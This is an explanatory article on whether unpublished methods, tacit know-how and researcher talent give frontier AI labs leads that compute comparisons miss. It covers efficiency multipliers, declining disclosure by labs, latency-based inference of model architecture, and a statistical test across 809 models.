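# Unpublished techniques, tacit know-how and researcher talent as hidden sources of AI lead

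## What a hidden lead is and how it compares with compute

In artificial intelligence, a hidden lead is an advantage over rival developers that a comparison of computing power does not show. It can come from unpublished methods, from the practical know-how of a company's staff, or from researchers whom its rivals lack. The question of who has such a lead comes up mostly for frontier labs, the developers whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Analysts who want to know which of these labs, or which country, is ahead usually start by comparing computing power.

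### The inputs to AI progress, and why people count compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the processing used to train, test and run models, and analysts often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Data is the text, images and worked tasks from which a model learns. Algorithms are the model's design, the procedure that trains it and the techniques for running it efficiently. People are an input too, because they choose the experiments and make the parts work together.

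Compute gets most of the attention partly because training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and capability has risen with it. The other reason is that outsiders can measure compute using evidence such as chip sales, data centres' electricity use and company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to estimate how much capacity five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI.

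Dividing such figures by a total gives compute share, the fraction of all relevant AI compute that one developer or country controls. The share depends heavily on which compute counts as relevant. OpenAI has about 28% of the five-lab total, but only about 11% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI takes as its reference figure for chips in operation worldwide. Ranking by ownership gives a different order. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab and everything else. OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest to serve users.

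Still, these are rough numbers for something countable. Nobody has a comparable count for methods or skill.

### What "secret sauce" covers

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the most careful definition of the methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition excludes trained models, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. An algorithmic secret, then, is an insight its holder has not published.

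They sort insights by the stage at which a developer uses them:

- **Training.** These insights improve the model before or during its main training run. The transformer is the famous case: a model design that relates all the words in a passage to one another in parallel, where earlier designs worked through them in sequence.
- **Post-training.** These change a model after that run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.
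- **Inference.** These make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which saves time.

All three examples are public now. "Secret sauce", the industry's phrase for the ones that are not, runs together things that behave quite differently.

Some insights fit in a sentence. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, for a fixed compute budget, developers should train smaller models on more text than was usual at the time. Anyone who heard this idea, known as Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, could have used it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that it cuts the compute a frontier model needs for a given accuracy by a factor of two to four.

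Other insights take the form of large engineering systems. A custom training pipeline can contain tens of thousands of lines of code, and a rival who learns that it exists still has to build their own.

A hidden lead can also come from tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people use but have not fully written down, or cannot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A researcher who can often guess which ones will disappoint saves the lab a lot of money, but may not be able to explain how they make those guesses.

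A training recipe may exist at once as code, as internal documents and as memories in its developers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that each form leaks in its own way. They also stress that a recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A method strengthens a lab by letting it do more with the same compute, so it is natural to express the method's value in compute.

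### Turning methods into months

The efficiency multiplier is the number of times more compute a rival would need to match a result without the better method. If a lab can train a model on 10,000 chips and its rival needs 20,000 of the same chips running for the same time to match it, the lab's multiplier is 2. Researchers call the product of the multiplier and the physical compute "effective compute".

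Lead time measures the advantage on a calendar: how many months pass before a rival matches a given capability. To convert one into the other, one needs the rate at which methods improve. Suppose that each year's improvements cut the compute for a fixed result by a factor g. A lab whose methods are t years ahead of a rival's then has a multiplier M, where

M = g^t, and so t = ln M / ln g.

If g = 3, a six-month lead is worth 3^0.5, or about 1.7 times the compute. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs a lead of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, to make up the difference. Gaps in compute spending can be that large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

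The formula describes a lead in methods with compute held equal, but the lags that analysts observe reflect differences in both. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

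A lag in months is not by itself evidence of a secret, because labs add chips while they improve their methods. For the same reason, the multiplier of 1.9 that the formula gives for seven months can't be taken at face value. If training compute grows fivefold a year while methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods reaches the leader's present level in ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of nearly five times in effective compute, and any mixture of chips and methods could account for it.

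### How fast methods improve

The figure of threefold a year goes back to the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E, A, B, α and β are constants. The paper then assumes that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by a factor that grows exponentially with time, and estimates that growth from 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to three. The conference version of the paper has a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

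This is now dated because the data stop in 2023 and cover only the main training run. They leave out post-training, and therefore reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before answering. Newer estimates are meant to cover more, but their results vary widely.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the recipe stays the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate of the gain from better methods is sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50 depending on the Llama family. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks the models that reached each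 capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median trend is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 60-fold, though the author's forecast is a more cautious 20-fold.

For inference, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models at a fixed benchmark score. Using only open models and excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency improved about threefold a year. The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is about 2.5-fold a year. It gives half the weight to the threefold inference estimate and splits the rest among three estimates of training efficiency.

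| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (range) | Worth of a six-month lead | Lead that offsets a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.5–64×) | 1.6× | 2.3 years |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025 | Inference, open models | 3× | 1.7× | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly main training run | 6× (1–50×) | 2.4× | 1.3 years |
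| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, author's forecast | 20× (2–200×) | 4.5× | 0.8 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50×) | 3.2× | 1 year |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Pooled, mainly inference | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 1.6× | 2.5 years |

The last row comes from the most recent paper, but three of its four ingredients describe roughly the decade from 2012, so its data are not the most recent. Nobody outside the labs has a good estimate for post-training, because the labs publish little about how much compute they spend on it.

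The lower figures also support each other less than their agreement suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year measure different things. It attributes most of the inference gain to distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can distil from the leader, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The very high catch-up rates therefore probably reflect how quickly the field closes in on an old result more than what a few months' head start is worth at the frontier.

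A deeper problem with the arithmetic is that it treats a method as worth the same multiplier at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that a modern transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. They trace most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose value grows with scale, the move to transformers and Chinchilla scaling. Their experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolate to 10^23, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is easier to believe that these changes are worth more at larger scales.

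In the usual model, capability C equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so A is calculated by dividing C by T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms add nothing until a lab has enough compute to exploit them. To the extent that this alternative holds, a secret is worth more to a lab that already has a lot of compute, and a small lab with a two-year lead in methods could still fall short of a rival with ten times the chips.

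Progress is also less steady than an annual rate suggests. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to roughly ten times more compute on some benchmarks. If only one lab has such a method, it gains that advantage in a single step and keeps it until another lab has the method too. An average rate for the whole field also hides differences between developers, which *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates at up to 61-fold.

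Threefold a year is still a reasonable round number for rough comparisons, but on Tadepalli's range alone, the lead needed to offset a tenfold compute gap could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5 years.

### Where opinion divides

Some analysts think compute decides who leads, and private methods add little because the largest gains require a lot of compute and rivals soon copy the rest. Others expect private methods to give the leading labs a growing advantage, as the labs publish less and use their own unreleased models for research. Others think the advantage lies in people and teams, whose know-how a rival cannot get from a paper or a stolen file. They disagree about how large these advantages are, how long they last, whether a few researchers decide the outcome, and whether outsiders or governments could detect a hidden lead.

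## What frontier labs no longer publish

Outsiders looking for a hidden lead start with what the labs publish, and the labs publish much less about their methods than they did in 2017. That year, eight researchers working at Google introduced the transformer in a paper that gave readers nearly everything they would need to repeat the work. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) described the architecture layer by layer, named the public datasets, and listed the training algorithm's settings down to the number of warm-up steps (4,000). It also reported that the larger model took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia chips. A footnote explained what each author had contributed.

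### The retreat from 2023 to 2026

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives few details of how OpenAI built the model. It discloses that GPT-4 is a transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". One chart shows that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Rivals could learn from this that such predictions were possible, but the report doesn't explain how to make them. The chart also gives compute only in multiples of GPT-4's own total, so readers can't work out the actual figure from it.

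Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer, but at the start of April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting to protect its competitive edge. The story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, and one researcher could not imagine DeepMind "putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

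If methods improve threefold a year and no rival finds the withheld ones independently, keeping them all secret for six months gives a lab an advantage equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute. The real effect is probably smaller, partly because some of the withheld papers were not technical secrets. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

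Meta was the main exception among the large American developers, because anyone could download its Llama models. But it released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. In April 2026 it also kept the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, private. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first AI model without open weights, and Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta would not make its design and code public.

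Meta partly reversed course later in the year. On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open-source AI (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026), and Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters. In October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). But Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta is now more open than it was in April, but less open than it was in the Llama years.

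### How much the labs disclose

The most detailed measurement comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered information on the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the result.

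The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney each scored 14. The average is not comparable with the 2024 average of 58, because 55 of the indicators are new, only nine are unchanged and the researchers made several stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

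The total score is a poor measure of how much a company reveals about its algorithms, because it includes points for things like a bug bounty or a clear data-retention policy. The 34 indicators on resources are more relevant. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of them, and Mistral and Midjourney met none. But 20 of these indicators concern data and nine concern compute. Only three concern training methods: the stages of training, the objective of each stage and access to the code. Architecture is covered in a separate group of indicators about the model, on which Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero.

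The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as were released without it. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so these counts don't represent the whole industry.

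This silence distorts other statistics. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably more because some labs stopped reporting them than because models stopped growing. If a lab reveals too little about its hardware, architecture and data, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. An outsider using that method could mistake a lab with an excellent secret technique for one with more chips.

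### Why labs withhold methods, and what they give up

When DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling results, any rival could get the same compute savings by reading the paper. A patent would not have helped much, because the applicant has to describe the invention in public and a lab can hardly check whether a competitor is using a patented training method inside its own data centre. Secrecy is cheaper and doesn't require going to court, but it offers no protection once a rival works out the same method.

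But Chinchilla also shows why publication is useful, because it corrected a common habit of training models that were too large. When a lab keeps its rules of thumb private, only its own staff can find such mistakes.

Researchers also want credit for their work and published papers they can show to their next employer, so a lab that forbids papers may lose some of the people it most wants to hire. OpenAI partly addressed this with its GPT-4 report, which omits the methods but ends with a long statement of who contributed to what.

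Publishing less also harms people outside the lab. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. She may well be right, but a lab in a close race has little reason to consider that loss. Wan and colleagues found that the five large companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and none is a frontier lab.

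### What labs still publish

Labs are more open about what their models can do and how they tested them for danger. Much of this appears in system cards, which describe a new model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI attached one to the GPT-4 report, and described how outside experts had attacked the model and how it used other models to make GPT-4 safer. Labs publish this safety research partly because they lose little if a rival copies it.

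Labs do not always publish the cards on time. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. California and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure about the risks of frontier models, but a lab can describe a risk in detail without revealing how it trained the model.

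Labs also share some technical work selectively. In a post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its work on running models cheaply as a repeated cycle of measuring how the system behaves in use, finding the largest gaps, making changes, and checking that the whole system improves. A competitor would learn more from a list of the changes that worked.

Chinese developers of open-weight models often disclose more about design. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model described three techniques that, as Epoch AI explained, helped it beat every other open base model of the time with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best:

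- **Multi-head latent attention** compresses what the model stores about earlier text, so that it needs less memory.
- **Changes to the mixture-of-experts design** improved an architecture in which only some of the model's parameters work on each token.
- **Multi-token prediction** trains the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, but both scored below average on the transparency index, at 32 and 26 respectively. Anyone who downloads a model can inspect its architecture, but not the data or training recipe that produced it.

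### Working out a method from a model's behaviour

When a lab will not describe its model, outsiders can sometimes learn about the design by using it. Epoch AI did this in 2026, starting from a difference in prices. OpenAI charged twice the normal input price when a request to a GPT-5.6 model exceeded 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charged the same price per token for Claude at any length. The two companies' models may have handled long texts differently.

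In a traditional transformer, each token attends to every token before it, so a prompt that is twice as long takes about four times as much attention work. Most of the model's other work only doubles. Epoch AI therefore measured the time T before a model produced its first token, and fitted the equation

T = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. The constant α covers fixed delays, β the work that grows in proportion to length, and γ the work that grows with its square. If γ is close to zero, the model is probably doing much less full attention.

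The prompts were passages of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens from Project Gutenberg books, with an instruction to reply only "OK". Epoch AI switched off the models' reasoning and put a new 16-digit number near the start of each prompt, so that the companies' servers could not reuse earlier processing of the text that followed. It also sent long and short prompts in random order, in case the servers were busier at some times than others.

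| Model | Requests | Estimate of γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

(The intervals come from a second fit that treats outliers slightly differently.)

Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt adds 0.07 seconds for Terra when the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and 0.22 seconds when it is a million. For Sonnet, it adds about 0.13 seconds at either length. The fitted curves put both models at about 11 seconds for 850,000 tokens, so Sonnet's steadier increase does not make it the faster model. Two other statistical methods, which allow for random server delays, gave curves of much the same shape.

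The evidence for Opus is much weaker. Its timings were so noisy that the interval includes both zero and Terra's value, and Epoch AI calls the result inconclusive. Near-linear growth is therefore only plausible for Opus, though it is well established for the other Claude 5 model.

Anthropic might be using methods found in open-weight models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Compute for linear attention grows in proportion to text length rather than with its square, so this mix cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. Other Chinese models use sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of earlier tokens, and OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use a sliding window that covers only recent text. Any of these methods, alone or combined, could make compute grow more slowly as the text gets longer.

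The timings cannot show which method Anthropic chose. They include time spent uploading, queueing and routing the request, and a company could flatten the curve without changing the model by assigning more chips to longer prompts. The timings also don't show how well each model uses a long text. If Anthropic's undisclosed method resembles the ones in Chinese open models, it gives little lead, since any rival can already copy the published version.

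Repeated tests can reveal changes. When Epoch AI tested later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol still had a strong quadratic term, but GPT-6.1 Sol's was 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol took a second longer than GPT-6 Sol to respond to the shortest prompts and about two seconds less on the longest. OpenAI probably changed the model or how it serves it.

Tests like these can only detect methods that affect speed or price. A better way to filter training data or run reinforcement learning might make a model more capable without changing either.

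Analysts use open models to infer many other unpublished details. Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6 to estimate the cost of serving AI models at scale, and a forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, uses the memory needs of DeepSeek V4 Pro to reason about Claude. Such estimates don't account for any better methods the closed lab may have.

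## The view that compute decides and private methods add little

Some analysts think outsiders lose little by not seeing the labs' methods, because the labs with the most compute would lead anyway. They accept that better methods drive much of AI progress, but argue that compute matters more to the differences between labs, because the most valuable methods soon become widely known, the ones that stay private add little, and a lab with more compute gets more out of both.

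### How compute buys better methods

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a lab can compete at the frontier with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Such a lab could invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or train on their models' outputs. But each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both labs adopt a technique that halves the cost of training, the gap is still tenfold.

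The smaller lab could get ahead only through invention, and the essay argues that invention probably favours the larger one. Researchers have to test whether a technique still works at scale before they trust it with an expensive training run, and labs spend most of their compute on experiments. A lab with ten times the compute can run ten times as many experiments of a given size, or the same number at ten times the size. It can also pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

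The essay concedes that this record doesn't prove the researchers needed all that compute. Many university groups could have managed the training runs in the 2017 transformer paper, which needed only eight chips. Some evidence suggests that testing ideas is the harder part. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and some small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

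Having little compute can also help a lab, because it pushes the lab to try risky techniques that could save a lot of compute. A frontier lab loses far more if an experimental recipe fails in its biggest run, so it may stick to what it knows. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, under this kind of pressure. But DeepSeek published both, so labs with ten times its compute could use them too.

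Epoch AI thinks training on a rival's outputs is more promising, and guesses that it might shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several. If it shrank the gap by a factor of three, and methods improve threefold a year, the smaller lab would still need methods about 13 months ahead of the leader's to catch up. A lab that relies on copying is unlikely to have them.

The essay concludes only that efficiency "probably" can't make up for a tenfold compute gap. Its author calls the evidence limited and thinks another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the answer. DeepSeek's R1 is a possible counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is 4 × 10^25. If the guess is right, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks within months, using a tenth of the training compute. However,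 DeepSeek was matching a model that already existed, which is easier than leading.

If compute decides who leads, gaps in capability should follow gaps in compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. It thinks American data centre construction and export controls on chips could widen both gaps over the next two or three years. Testing whether the two gaps move together would require good figures for the labs' total compute over time, which nobody has.

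The argument also applies much less to labs closer in size. On Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a lead in methods of about four months would offset the first gap, and one of 11 months the second. So someone could accept everything in the essay and still think that private methods decide the order among the top few labs.

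### Methods that are worth more at larger scale

A tenfold lead in compute can also give more than a tenfold advantage, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which removed or replaced parts of a small modern transformer, such as its optimizer or its way of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

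Most of these parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. A lab with five secret tricks, each worth 1.5 times the compute, therefore probably has an advantage well below the 7.6-fold that multiplication gives.

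To measure how fast the transformer's own advantage grows with scale, the authors fitted a curve for each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the model's error, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the two designs reach the same error, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. A transformer with the parts that were usual in 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed the slope.

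Chinchilla scaling, which corrected a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues that made models too large, also matters more in larger runs. Under the formula in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, switching rules gives a gain of only 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP. The gain is 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for compute budgets in 2023, and about 46 times if the formula is extrapolated to 10^25. A small lab would hardly notice the mistake, while a large one would waste most of its compute. The paper suggests that nobody corrected the rule until 2022 partly because the mistake mattered little before then and took many large training runs to find.

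Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues put total gains over the LSTM by 2023 at about 3,360-fold. The move to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling for 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they counted accounts for a factor of 2.6. Ho and colleagues had originally credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of nine years' progress, compared with 72% in the newer paper.

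Probably the best argument that hidden leads are small is that major advances were published. Google published the transformer and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling, so every serious lab has both. If the methods that labs now keep private resemble the ordinary refinements, even a large collection of them may be worth only a small multiple of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have yielded a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth only about 14% more compute.

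The exact figures are uncertain. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter either way moves the total to anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves must still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that the two big changes account for most of the progress is more robust, because it holds in every version.

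A more serious limitation is that the study could cover only methods its authors had heard of. They acknowledge that it may miss less widely known innovations, which would include a lab's best secrets. Its experiments also cover nothing after 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that the study underestimated at least one public method. The study credits mixture-of-experts designs with a fixed twofold gain, but one later paper estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another estimates 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. Forethought thinks that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models probably also works better at scale, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

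Small labs may still be able to discover methods that favour large labs. The transformer beat the LSTM about eightfold even in tiny experiments, so a small lab could have noticed the advantage. Chinchilla scaling is a better example of a finding that only a large lab was likely to make. If one large lab finds the next method of this kind and keeps it private, its advantage will grow as it adds chips. Secrets between large labs are therefore no less valuable, even though such methods make small challengers less of a threat.

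### How much insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders try to estimate how useful a frontier lab's private information is. Buck imagines choosing between a job at such a lab, with access to that information, and a crystal ball that shows what well-connected outsiders will know some months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The lab employees Buck asked, who can see the private methods, gave a similar answer on average.

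A 2.5-month lead in methods is worth about 1.3 times the compute if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.6 times if they improve tenfold. Neither comes close to offsetting a tenfold gap in compute. But Buck's question was about information that helps make AI safe, and a rival would want different information. The post ranks algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge, partly because most details of a model's architecture have no bearing on safety, though some of those details could still be worth a lot of money.

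Buck and Anders also claim that AI companies don't have much secret sauce. Their main reason is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite less compute and worse data. They acknowledge that developers probably trained the open models partly on closed models' outputs, so the gap in capability understates the gap in methods. A reader who replied to *How useful is the information you get* on the forum LessWrong thinks the open models are further behind than they look, because their developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. The same reader still agrees that the labs have little secret sauce and that compute explains most of their lead.

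The post gives some examples of secrets that did matter. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about Chinchilla scaling before DeepMind published it, which gave the three labs an advantage over everyone else but not over each other. OpenAI's work on reasoning models is a better example of a hidden lead. The project existed by November 2023 and stayed private for at least ten months, until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the gain on some benchmarks was equivalent to using about ten times more compute, so for most of a year this one secret may have been worth as much as the whole gap described in Epoch AI's April 2026 essay.

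Buck suspects that the labs now have fewer secrets of this kind. Buck hears a lot of gossip, but gossip is weak evidence about secrets that a lab keeps well. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its reasoning work, which suggests that even insiders can misjudge what their rivals know.

### A statistical test with 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tests the question with data. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT collected 809 models dating from October 2022 to March 2025. Most came from the company Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open-weight models, and the researchers added closed models from other sources. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its parameter count times its number of training tokens. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice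 test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses.

They then estimated this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and c is its compute. The left side, the logarithm of the odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The period effect δ is the progress that all developers share, which the authors estimate by splitting the data into three periods. The developer effect ν, which they call the secret sauce, is how much better or worse one developer's models score than those of small developers, given the same compute and period. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

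The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would lift a model from 50% to about 69%. It also provides a way to turn any other effect into an equivalent amount of compute. An effect δ is worth a multiplier M if

0.789 × log₁₀(M × c) = 0.789 × log₁₀(c) + δ,

and therefore M = 10^(δ/0.789). The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877, or about 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times more compute to get the same score. The middle period has an effect of 0.702, which is worth slightly more, so the study found no shared progress at all between the second period and the third. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the period effects are rough.

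The same conversion works for developers:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Multiplier | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
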